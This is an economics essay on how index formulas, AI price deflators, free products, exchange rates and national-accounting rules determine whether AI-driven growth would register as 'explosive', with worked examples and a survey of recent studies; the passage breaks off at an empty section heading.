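Suppose computing makes up 10 percent of spending. In one year its quantity rises tenfold and its price falls to a tenth, while everything else grows by 2 percent at constant prices.

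| | First-year price | First-year quantity | Second-year price | Second-year quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1.00 | 10 | $0.10 | 100 |
| Everything else | $1.00 | 90 | $1.00 | 91.8 |

Total spending rises from $100 to $101.80. The four formulas give very different rates of real growth.

| Formula | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | (100 × $1 + 91.8 × $1) / $100 = 1.918 | 92 percent |
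| Paasche | $101.80 / (10 × $0.10 + 90 × $1) = 1.1187 | 12 percent |
| Fisher | √(1.918 × 1.1187) = 1.4648 | 46 percent |
| Continuous | 10^0.1 × 1.02^0.9 = 1.282 | 28 percent |

The year counts as explosive under Laspeyres and Fisher but not under the other two, because the formulas assign different values to the 90 extra units of computing. Those units are worth $90 at the old price and $9 at the new price. They are worth about $23 if each unit is valued at the price when it was added and the price falls steadily as the quantity rises. Adding $1.80 for everything else to that $23 gives a continuous growth rate of 24.8 percent, which compounds to 28 percent over the year.

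If people always spend a tenth of their budget on computing, the continuous index also measures their gain in living standards, because they would value the actual change as much as having 28 percent more of everything. The Fisher figure of 46 percent is therefore too high for them. Fisher approximates the continuous index well when prices and quantities change moderately. If computing had grown by 20 percent and its price had fallen in proportion, Laspeyres would give 3.8 percent and Paasche 3.5 percent, so the choice of index would matter little.

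National statistical offices already use different price weights. Most European offices value each year's output at the previous year's prices, the Laspeyres method. They would report 92 percent growth for an economy where BEA would report 46 percent.

The growth figure also depends on how often statisticians collect prices. If computing output rose and its price fell at a steady pace through the year, calculating a Fisher index for each quarter and multiplying the four results would give 29 percent, just under the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement that agencies sample prices often enough would therefore make it harder to count this year as explosive. The official figure would still be 46 percent, because BEA adjusts its quarterly indexes to agree with its annual ones.

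### Fixed base years and chaining

Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Suppose the changes in the example repeat for three years. At first-year prices, growth is 92 percent in the first year, 470 percent in the second and 823 percent in the third. Computing makes up a growing share of the total because each unit is still valued at a dollar, even when it sells for a tenth of a cent. Measured growth approaches 900 percent a year, the growth rate of computing alone, although people still spend less than a tenth of their money on computing.

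Chain weighting avoids this by calculating growth between each pair of neighbouring years, using weights from those two years, and multiplying the results. With annual Fisher links, growth in the three years is 46, 46 and 45 percent. Output ends at about three times its starting level, compared with 101 times at fixed prices. When a good gets cheaper, its weight can also fall much further than in this example. If the quantity of computing only doubled in the first year while its price fell to a tenth, its share of spending would drop from 10 to 2 percent, and rapid growth in computing the next year would count for about a fifth as much.

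Fixed weights also understate growth before the base year, according to BEA, because they value goods that were once scarce and expensive at their later, lower prices. BEA used to update the base year every five years, which changed past growth rates each time. Trammell uses an extreme example to illustrate why a fixed base year would be a poor way to detect explosive growth. If the oceans turned into orange juice, output at the old prices would be enormous, but people would merely have a lot of free orange juice.

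Chaining has drawbacks. The components of GDP in chained dollars don't add up to the total, and BEA warns that chained-dollar levels exaggerate the importance of goods such as computers, whose output grows quickly while their prices fall. AI's share of current-dollar spending is therefore a better measure of how large it has become. Chained growth can also depend on the order in which goods appear and improve.

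The difference also matters for forecasts from growth models. Models with several goods often express all output in units of one of them, the numeraire. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2019), in *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models*, find that the resulting GDP figures differ considerably from those of a Fisher index. In the computing example, output grows by 1.8 percent in units of everything else and by 918 percent in units of computing. A model's prediction of 30 percent growth is comparable with official GDP growth only if the modeller combines the goods in a similar way.

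### Adjusting prices for quality

So far we have assumed that a unit of computing is the same in both years. In practice, products improve, and statisticians have to separate the improvement from the price change. The simplest method is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of an identical product from one period to the next. It works well for standard goods but can miss improvements that arrive in new products. Suppose a new AI model is twice as capable as the old one and sells at the same price, while the old one's price stays the same. A matched-model index records no price change, even though each dollar now buys twice the capability.

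A hedonic index uses the characteristics of each product to estimate what the same quality would cost at different dates. For AI models the regression can take the form

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + ε

where p is a model's price, θ is its measured capability, β is how strongly price rises with capability, and ε is the part of the price that the equation does not explain. The term δ_t captures the price level in month t for a model of given capability, so changes in δ_t trace the quality-adjusted price.

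Epoch AI used a different method for its September 2026 estimate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The rate was 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

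These studies track the cheapest model that passes a fixed standard, whereas a deflator has to cover everything people buy. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indexes for text and code models from list prices between January 2025 and July 2026. The matched-model index fell 7 percent a year, and the main hedonic index fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the hedonic decline came entirely from improvements in the capability of the models on sale.

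The table shows how much these differences could affect GDP if people spend a constant amount on AI services, all of this spending is final, and nothing else changes. The figures use the continuous index.

| Price measure | Fall in price per year | Growth added if AI is 1 percent of spending | Growth added if AI is 10 percent of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models (Zhu) | 7 percent | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
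| Hedonic index (Zhu) | 40 percent | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Fixed benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 92 percent | 2.6 points | 29 points |

If AI made up a tenth of spending, the slowest measure would make growth look ordinary, while the fastest would by itself bring growth almost to the explosive threshold. The same people could be using the same AI systems in both cases.

None of the three measures is ready to use as a deflator. The 13-fold figure tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, but many buyers keep moving to better models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the figure may also partly reflect the tests. Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by use raised the estimated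 price decline from 86 to 95 percent a year, faster than Epoch's rate. This subset comes from a single marketplace, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 40 percent figure as a ceiling.

Zhu also found that the result depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs of contamination, meaning that the answers may have been in the models' training data. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of models. But under one treatment of measurement error, it cut the estimated price decline from about 53 to 30 percent a year, because a hedonic index depends on how far apart models are on the scale as well as their ranking.

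Another problem is that companies charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text, and a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same job. Zhu's data did not show that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, but they were too limited to rule it out.

### What statistical agencies do now

Official statistics don't yet include a price index that captures the fall in the cost of AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that national accounts have no separate category for AI and include it in assets such as software and computing equipment. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that researchers still need to develop constant-quality deflators for AI spending. The official price index for US software investment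 fell by about 3 percent from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics prices consumer software by matched models, without hedonic adjustment, and BEA uses the resulting index to deflate consumer spending on software. The index fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years, then rose about 20 percent from November 2025 to March 2026, an annual rate of 73 percent. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, attribute between a tenth and a quarter of the rise to flash drives and blank discs, which the consumer price category includes but the GDP category does not. They suspect that part of the rest reflects unmeasured quality improvements. If a company adds AI features to a program and raises the subscription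 price, the index can count the whole increase as inflation. If spending is unchanged, a 20 percent rise in the index cuts measured real output of software by 17 percent, even if the software has improved.

Statisticians dealt with a similar problem when computers were improving quickly. BEA produced hedonic price indexes for computers in the 1980s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now adjusts computer prices using the cost of components such as memory, storage and processors. AI capability has no comparable set of components with market prices. Agencies could use benchmark scores instead, but would face the problems that Zhu found with the capability scale. More accurate prices for AI services would also affect GDP less directly when firms buy the services, because those purchases are usually intermediate inputs.

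### Free products and GDP-B

A product that is free in both years has a weight of zero in all four formulas, no matter how fast its use grows. If a million people use a free chatbot one year and a billion the next, consumer spending on it is still zero. Improving its quality doesn't affect the growth figure either, because there is no spending to deflate.

GDP-B, proposed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, would add the benefits (the "B") of such products to GDP. As Trammell describes the method, researchers regularly survey people about how much money they would accept to give up a product. The answers supply the missing value, even for a new product that is free from the day it appears. In the original work, counting the benefits of Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

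Free products would have to provide very large benefits to turn ordinary growth into explosive growth this way. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so for free products alone to add 30 percent in a year, the value people place on them would have to rise by $9 trillion, or more than $25,000 per person. The next year would require an even larger increase. If people each came to value a free AI assistant at $5,000 a year, that would produce a one-time increase in GDP-B of less than 6 percent.

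The answers are also hard to interpret at that scale. People may find it easy to say how much money they would accept to give up one app for a month, but much harder to value an AI system that has become their doctor, accountant and teacher. Forecasts should therefore give GDP-B its own name and threshold, since predicting 30 percent growth in GDP-B is different from predicting 30 percent growth in official GDP.

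### Adding countries together

The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) determines how much each country counts in world growth. The United States produces roughly 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates but only about 15 percent at PPP. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, US growth would have to reach 107 percent at market rates, or 183 percent at PPP, to bring world growth to 30 percent. The effect is reversed for China, whose share is about 20 percent at PPP and 17 percent at market rates.

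PPP is better for comparing the quantities that people in different countries consume, while market rates better reflect what a country can buy from abroad, including chips and energy. But growth figures based on market rates have to exclude currency movements. If each year's output were converted at that year's exchange rates, a 10 percent rise of every other currency against the dollar would add about 7 percent to world output in dollars, even if no one produced more. The usual solutions are to fix exchange rates at their base-year levels or to average national growth rates, as the IMF does.

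Fixed exchange rates create the same problem as fixed prices when one country's output and relative prices change very quickly. For example, US output might double every year while US prices halve relative to everyone else's, because the growth is concentrated in computing and AI services that become cheaper as their output grows. At base-year prices and exchange rates, the US share of the world economy rises rapidly, and world growth rises from 28 percent in the first year to 42 percent in the second. With chained weights, the US share stays near a quarter and world growth stays at about 23 percent by the Fisher formula, so the world never reaches the threshold even though US output doubles every year.

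PPP rates are also slow to update. They come from international price surveys that the World Bank coordinates every few years, and statisticians extrapolate the rates in between. An economy growing by 30 percent a year could double before the next survey showed how its prices had changed.

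## Can technology and living standards explode while real GDP does not?

Better price data would solve many of the problems in the previous section, but an August 2026 essay by Trammell describes one that would remain even if statisticians tracked every price and quantity perfectly. Technology and living standards could improve explosively while real GDP grew at an ordinary rate, and real GDP could explode while people gained little. Trammell thinks that, given two random possible futures through 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

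### When real growth measures welfare

Trammell applies the continuous index, with its constantly updated spending shares, to consumption. The result measures how well off people are if they all have the same homothetic preferences, meaning that they divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are.

Under these conditions, a single utility function U can represent everyone's preferences in such a way that doubling every quantity doubles U. Shoppers buy each good up to the point where the last dollar spent on it adds as much to U as the last dollar spent on anything else. A good's share of spending, σ_i, therefore equals the percentage by which U rises when the quantity of that good rises by 1 percent. Weighting each good's growth rate g_i by its share then gives the growth rate of U itself:

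g = Σ σ_i g_i = (dU/dt) / U

U depends only on what people consume now, so it makes no difference which goods became plentiful first.

Real preferences are not like this. A starving person spends a far larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does. Once the conditions fail, measured growth can depend on the order of events. Suppose some people buy only tea and others buy only coffee. The tea drinkers have 90 percent of all income in the first year, the coffee drinkers have 90 percent in the second, and the output of each drink doubles once. If tea doubles in the first year and coffee in the second, real consumption grows by a factor of about 3.5. If coffee doubles first, it grows by only 15 percent, even though both cases start and end with the same quantities and incomes.

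In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Trammell applies this to American history by imagining a United States that matches the real one in 1950 and 2025 but gets the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic preferences, any growth figure could come from some history with the same beginning and end. Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". The interviewer, Anson Ho, would still call it one, and compares it to work in physics, which depends on an object's path as well as where it ends up. Ho's comparison seems right. People can measure such a number and bet on it, but they can't use it to tell how far technology has advanced.

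### A new good that slows growth

Trammell's simplest example, which Trammell and Jones (2026) also use in *When GDP Misleads*, begins with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and once these are established, their quantity grows by 1 percent a year. Each good can give people only so much utility. As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less and less, and people end up spending nearly all their money on quartets. Real GDP growth is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending, so it falls towards 1 percent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they have music too.

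A fixed set of goods can do only so much for people, however rich they are. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person of the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today, according to Trammell and Jones, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*.

The table works through a version of the quartet example. People start with 10 units of food, and quartets quickly reach 1 unit. Consuming c units of either good gives utility of c/(1+c), which never exceeds 1. Real GDP is 1 just before the first quartet.

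| Years after quartets arrive | Growth with quartets | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP without | Utility with quartets | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.1 percent | 20 | 11 | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 34 | 132 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

The arrival of quartets raises real GDP nearly tenfold in this calculation, because it values each fraction of a quartet at the price people would pay for it. Actual statistics would miss much of that gain. Even with the full gain counted, the economy without quartets has the higher real GDP after about 65 years and nearly four times as much after a century, although its people are worse off throughout.

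If quartets then gradually disappeared, real GDP would fall to about 1 percent of its original level, although people would still have 132 times as much food as at the start. In an economy that never had quartets, people would have the same amount of food, but real GDP would be 132 times its original level.

### Unlimited goods and constant growth

Growth slows in that example because it is hard to increase the number of quartets. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes unlimited, but measured growth stays constant. Goods lie along a line, numbered by n. Productivity in making good n at time t is 1/(n−t), which rises hyperbolically and becomes infinite when t reaches n, at which point the good becomes free. The utility from x units of any good is 1−e^(−x), which approaches 1 as people consume more.

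Let i = n−t be the time left until a good becomes free. With the budget that Trammell chooses, people buy −ln(i) units of each good that is less than one unit of time from becoming free, and nothing further off. Two quantities then determine what each good adds to growth:

- its weight in spending is −4i ln(i)
- its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i ln(i))

Multiplying these always gives 4, so adding up the goods between i = 0 and i = 1 gives a constant growth rate of 4, or 400 percent per unit of time. Goods that are about to become free grow extremely fast, but people spend almost nothing on them. Utility keeps rising by 1 per unit of time because more and more goods become available in unlimited quantities.

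Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so if people consumed only old stories, the growth rate of every good would already have exploded. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model's unit of time has no specified length. If a good takes a century to go from its first sale to being free, growth is 4 percent a year. If AI cut this to ten years for every good, growth would be 40 percent a year. So measured growth can stay constant while the output of each good explodes, but it would still rise if the whole sequence sped up.

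In Trammell's models, new goods hold back growth much as tasks that only humans can do would in other models. But new goods can hold back growth even when machines do everything.

Trammell tentatively suggests that a model like this helps explain why growth at the frontier has been nearly constant. New goods start with a small share of spending, the share rises as they get cheaper, and it falls again once people have nearly as much as they want. James Bessen has documented this pattern for several important categories of goods. When Ho asked for numbers describing the curve, Trammell could only point to Bessen's work and suggest more case studies. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2024) similarly shows that if a constant number of new goods appears each year, measured GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

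### Why GDP seems to track prosperity

People are generally better off in countries with higher GDP, in booms than in recessions, and today than in the past. Trammell accepts this but shows that all three patterns could hold even if faster growth always meant a worse future.

Suppose the quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year, the next good invented grows by 5/2 percent, the one after that by 5/3 percent, and so on. With n goods, long-run growth is 5/n percent. An economy that stops at five goods grows by 1 percent a year, while one that reaches ten grows by only 0.5 percent, even though its people are better off. Yet in any one year, the country with the higher GDP can afford more of every good that exists. A bad harvest or a recession lowers both GDP and welfare. Over a century, both rise as old goods become more plentiful and new ones appear.

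The historical record can't show how GDP would compare across possible futures, because it contains only the path that people took. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, since they have access to largely the same inventions.

A greater variety of goods might slow growth in practice, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products, so each may improve more slowly. New products also start out expensive and scarce. If producers learn mainly by making things, they may expand output of a new product more slowly than output of an established one. But output of some new goods, such as semiconductors, has grown unusually fast, so new goods could equally raise measured growth.

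### The case for very fast growth

Trammell still considers very fast GDP growth the natural central case if machines can do everything, including build more machines. As in the earlier economy whose only input is capital it can produce itself, growth then depends on the share of output invested and on output per unit of capital, which here is the number of new robots a robot can build in a year. To show how large that number might be, Trammell notes that some octopuses can reproduce 250,000-fold in a year. If a fifth of output went into robots that multiplied this fast and spending patterns stayed the same, real GDP would grow by 5 million percent a year, over a million times today's rate.

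General-purpose machines could also make the next thousand years of ordinary progress in ten years by doing everything a hundred times faster. Trammell finds this argument strong but not conclusive. Some research has to happen in sequence, however many machines are available, and machines might shift production towards different goods instead of just speeding it up.

Trammell gives about a one in three chance that scarce goods permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. These could be natural resources, historical artefacts, beaches or human contact. For a fully automated economy without such a bottleneck, the middle half of the estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which leaves a quarter of the probability below ten times. Together these give an even chance that growth peaks at no more than about ten times its current rate:

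1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Trammell's median is therefore close to the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. The peak has to last until output has grown about tenfold, which takes almost nine years at 30 percent, so a single year above 30 percent should be somewhat more likely than such a peak.

New goods also matter less to these odds than to the rest of the essay. Of the 50 percentage points, 33 come from goods in fixed supply. The other 17 cover every reason for slow growth in a fully automated economy, including regulation and slow adoption as well as new goods. In Trammell's models, new goods can keep measured growth low after full automation, but there is little evidence about how likely this is.

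The uncertainty is still large because explosive growth would soon take people far beyond anything they have experienced. After 25 years of 30 percent annual growth, real GDP would be about 700 times as large. Trammell thinks this gap is, in some sense, bigger than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life today. He has no idea how people would then choose between more variety and larger quantities.

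### Would old prices be better?

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, also argues that real GDP can hide a technological revolution. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, which seems far too low to Wentworth. In 1960, the equivalent of a smartphone or laptop would have cost at least a hundred times the average person's annual income, if anyone could have made one at all.

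Wentworth explains the low figure with a hypothetical economy that produces only apples and brass. People start with 3 units of each, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units. Total output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36 percent at the new ones. Wentworth argues that real GDP calculated with recent prices mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, so it would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI.

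This claim is too strong for chained GDP. By BEA's Fisher formula, output in the apples-and-brass economy grows by 102 percent, so the revolution in brass shows up clearly. Wentworth acknowledges that BEA uses chaining, but thinks the long-run lesson is much the same. Chaining counts a technology's growth while people are buying it, weighted by its share of their spending. If people had always spent 1 percent of their budgets on transistors, a trillion-fold increase in the number of transistors would have raised real output by 32 percent. A good that becomes cheap can even gain weight in GDP if people then spend more on it in total.

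Wentworth suggests using old prices to judge how "crazy" the future would look to someone today, though not how much better it would be. Trammell doubts that old prices would be a good guide even to how crazy it would look. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply, and someone else invented a car that ran on it, output valued at caviar's old price could soar without the world looking very strange.

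### Does good statistical practice solve the problem?

The good statistical practice that Erdil and Besiroglu require can make a large difference to measured growth. Two scholars at MIT used AI to extract product descriptions from nearly a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for quality. On their index, consumption of goods grew 39-fold from 1900 to 1990, compared with 10.3-fold on existing indexes, according to City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026). That is a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in annual growth.

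But with better practice, measured growth would still slow when people switch to quartets. A perfect statistical agency would report growth close to 1 percent, which would correctly count as non-explosive under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Their condition makes the definition easier to apply by specifying which measurement to use, but the result still isn't a measure of technology or living standards, and they don't present it as one.

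The same problem affects GDP-B, which adds the value of free products, and proposals to count housework such as cooking. These additions would make the total more complete, but measured growth would still depend on the order in which goods appeared. Total factor productivity also has this problem, because economists calculate it from real output.

Economists are also working on price indices that allow for non-homothetic preferences, meaning spending patterns that change with income. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) proposes a way to do this without observing the same people repeatedly, and finds that allowing for these changes matters more than allowing for differences in taste. Such indices can improve estimates of what price changes cost people with particular preferences, but official real GDP would still depend on its history.

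Even so, measured growth above 30 percent in a single year would be good evidence that people were rapidly getting more of things they still pay for. Over a short enough period, the continuous index measures the value of people's additional goods at current prices, as a share of their spending. Growth of 3 percent would be much weaker evidence that technology was advancing slowly.

### Measuring welfare more directly

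Some alternatives to GDP combine income or consumption with other things people value. The human development index adds health and education, and the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. French GDP per person was about two thirds of the American figure in 2005, but Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* reports that French living standards are about 92 percent of the American level by Jones and Klenow's measure. Such measures give a fuller picture, but those that include real consumption or GDP share its dependence on history.

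Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead of real consumption. Economists infer the VSL from what people will give up to reduce their risk of death. If workers require an extra $1,000 a year to accept one additional death per 10,000 workers, the VSL is $10 million.

What people will pay to stay alive depends on how good they expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they would otherwise enjoy the money. If W is the utility a person expects from the rest of life and u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar of spending, then

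VSL = W / u′

So W grows at the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of u′. Nobody can observe u′ directly, but interest rates reveal how fast people expect it to change. Suppose savings earn 5 percent and people discount future utility by 1 percent a year. They will save up to the point where they expect a dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to them next year. In general,

growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

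where ρ is the rate at which people discount future utility and i is the interest rate. The formula works with current-dollar figures, so it needs no deflator. New goods, better health and greater freedom can all raise W.

In Trammell and Jones's calculation, the American value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0 percent a year from 1940 to 2024. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If the VSL is instead assumed to rise in proportion to income, the increase is fivefold. Conventional calculations, which use a fixed formula to convert real consumption into utility, show utility roughly doubling.

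These results are very sensitive to the inputs. Adding one percentage point to the interest rate lowers annual utility growth by one point. Trammell and Jones find that if the right interest rate is 4 points above the return on short-term US government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

The results by period are also hard to believe. Lifetime utility grows by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 1.1 percent in the 1950s, then falls by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024. That implies a decline of about a fifth since 1980, during the spread of personal computers, the internet and smartphones. One likely reason is that the series joins estimates for young men up to 1980 to a government figure for 2024. Trammell warns in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that different ways of estimating the VSL give very different values, so extending the series to the present may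 not be very informative.

The VSL can also rise for reasons other than better lives. People might stop believing in heaven, become more concerned about those they would leave behind, or overestimate the dangers of certain jobs. Trammell and Jones call their calculation only suggestive.

The method would be hard to use during an AI boom. Its main historical series has one estimate per decade, and an economy growing by 30 percent a year would expand almost fourteenfold between estimates. If machines did all the work, economists could not use wages to infer the value of avoiding risk and would have to rely on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars. Using the method to define explosive progress would also require a new threshold, because a 30 percent rise in output would normally raise lifetime utility by far less than 30 percent.

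## Does output made by and for AI systems count?

GDP includes only some of what AI systems make for one another. It counts a new robot as investment even if the robot only builds more robots, but it leaves out the electricity the robot runs on because that is an intermediate input. An economy could therefore meet the usual definition of explosive growth while people consumed hardly more than before.

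### Final and intermediate uses of AI

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace how AI services enter US GDP. A personal ChatGPT subscription is household consumption. If OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud, the cost is research and development, which counts as investment. The Defense Department's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending, and a foreign firm's use of Google's American data centres is an export. These are all final uses, so they add to GDP directly. But a carmaker that pays for AI to run its production line is buying an intermediate input, and so is a company that buys ChatGPT for its staff. Such purchases raise GDP only if they help the buyer produce more.

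Nobody has data on how AI services divide between final and intermediate use. Carpinelli and colleagues assume a large share still goes to final users, because most other firms have only begun to adopt AI.

The form of the contract can also affect what counts. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, through which five international organisations oversee the accounting rules, recommends treating AI licences like software licences. Its *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* allows a licence to count as an investment if the firm expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract buy a service, which for a firm is normally an intermediate input. If thousands of firms replaced monthly subscriptions with five-year licences, measured investment would rise even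 if the AI did the same work.

### Where an AI agent's purchases would appear

With few exceptions, the national accounts record final consumption only by households, the non-profit bodies that serve them, and governments. The European Union's *(EU) No 549/2013* (2013), which gives the rules legal force, treats production as the function of corporations. The latest international rules also record some final consumption by central banks, according to Singh (2025).

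Under these rules, an AI agent is an asset of whoever holds it, not a consumer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also treats AI systems and data as assets of their holders. An agent's purchases therefore appear in the accounts of its owner or user. Groceries that a personal AI assistant orders are household consumption. Computing time that a company's agent rents to answer customers' questions is an intermediate input, and a server it orders is investment.

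Suppose the company's agent also spends $100 on recorded music for its own purposes. The musicians' value added rises by $100 and the company's falls by $100, so GDP stays the same. If a person had bought the music with money they would otherwise not have spent, GDP would have been $100 higher.

Setting up a company for the agent wouldn't change this, because companies can't consume either. If the law allowed AI systems to own property and spend money for themselves, statisticians would have to decide whether to treat them as households. Until then, most trade among AI systems in short-lived services would cancel out of GDP, while any lasting machines and software they built would count in full.

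### How the accounts record the data-centre boom

Furman's November 2026 estimate of how much the data-centre boom has added to US GDP illustrates these rules. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman considers only the spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumes that 75 percent of it is imported. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers but only about 10 percent for construction.

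An imported server adds equally to US investment and US imports. GDP includes investment and subtracts imports, so the purchase has no direct effect on GDP. Imports account for about 1 percentage point of the extra spending, which leaves about 0.3 points of American production. Furman then ran the spending through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which allows for knock-on spending and higher interest rates, and the effect on GDP was still about 0.3 percent. The effect reaches about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 if the boom levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, or about 0.7 percent if the boom keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year.

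Estimates of how much technology investment contributed to US growth differ greatly depending on whether they account for imports. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg 2025) reports Furman's calculation that, without information processing equipment and software, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That calculation removes the investment but still subtracts the imported equipment. After netting out technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about a fifth of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to technology investment. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* finds that the investment and the imports roughly cancelled out, except in the second quarter.

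Imports cancel out in GWP because they are another country's exports. A server assembled in Mexico adds to Mexican output, and its chips add to Taiwanese output. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so Furman's 1.3 percent of US GDP is about a third of a percent of GWP. That is four times the part produced in the United States, though some of the spending may have displaced other investment.

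### What the 2025 accounting rules change

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), the international manual for national accounts, keeps the basic framework of the previous edition, from 2008, which did not mention AI. The working group's guidance for the update places AI within computer software, as a category that countries can show separately. It defines AI as a computer program that runs a system capable of human-like recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. AI therefore counts as something that firms produce and own. The OECD notes that AI investment still has no standard definition as a separate asset category.

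A larger change is that data now count as a produced asset. Singh explains that the 2008 rules included databases but not the information in them. The working group recommends recording the cost of a training dataset under data, so that statisticians don't count it again as part of the AI system. It treats the continuing data services an AI system needs, such as weather feeds for a self-driving tractor, as intermediate inputs. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a BEA estimate that counting the data that firms produce for their own use would raise the contribution of information technology capital to US growth by about a third for 2002 to 2024.

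A wider definition of investment mostly raises the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that growth rates rose only marginally when BEA began counting research and development as investment in 2013, because BEA also revised past years. If it had revised only the latest year, the change of definition would have looked like growth. A test of a 30 percent growth threshold should therefore compare two years under the same definition.

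The update also gives more prominence to net domestic product (NDP), which subtracts the wear on capital and will also subtract the depletion of natural resources. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Update of the 2008 SNA* calls real NDP growth the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, to be published alongside GDP growth. The 2008 manual already said that "theoretically, value added is a net concept", in a passage that the United Nations quotes.

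### An AI sector that reinvests everything

A simple example shows how the three measures of growth differ. The human economy starts at 95, and both it and human consumption grow by 2 percent a year. An AI sector starts at 5, doubles every year and uses everything it makes to expand itself, so all its output is investment. Prices stay constant.

To calculate net product, suppose the AI sector's equipment loses half its value each year. To double its stock in a year, the sector has to build three new units for every two it already has. One of the three only makes up for wear, so a third of the sector's output is replacement. The table leaves out wear in the human economy.

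| Year | Human economy | AI sector | Growth in gross product | Growth in net product | Growth in human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 96.9 | 10 | 6.9 percent | 5.3 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 98.8 | 20 | 11.2 percent | 8.3 percent | 2 percent |
| 3 | 100.8 | 40 | 18.5 percent | 13.6 percent | 2 percent |
| 4 | 102.8 | 80 | 29.8 percent | 22.5 percent | 2 percent |
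| 5 | 104.9 | 160 | 44.9 percent | 35.5 percent | 2 percent |

Growth in gross product falls just short of the 30 percent threshold in year four and easily passes it in year five, when the AI sector produces 60 percent of all output. Human consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. By year ten, total output is nearly doubling each year, and the human economy makes up about 2 percent of it. People then consume 22 percent more than at the start.

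This result depends heavily on the assumption of constant prices. If the prices of AI goods instead fell as fast as their quantities grew, the sector would stay at 5 percent of spending, and a continuously updated index would show total growth of about 5.5 percent every year.

### Gross product, net product or consumption?

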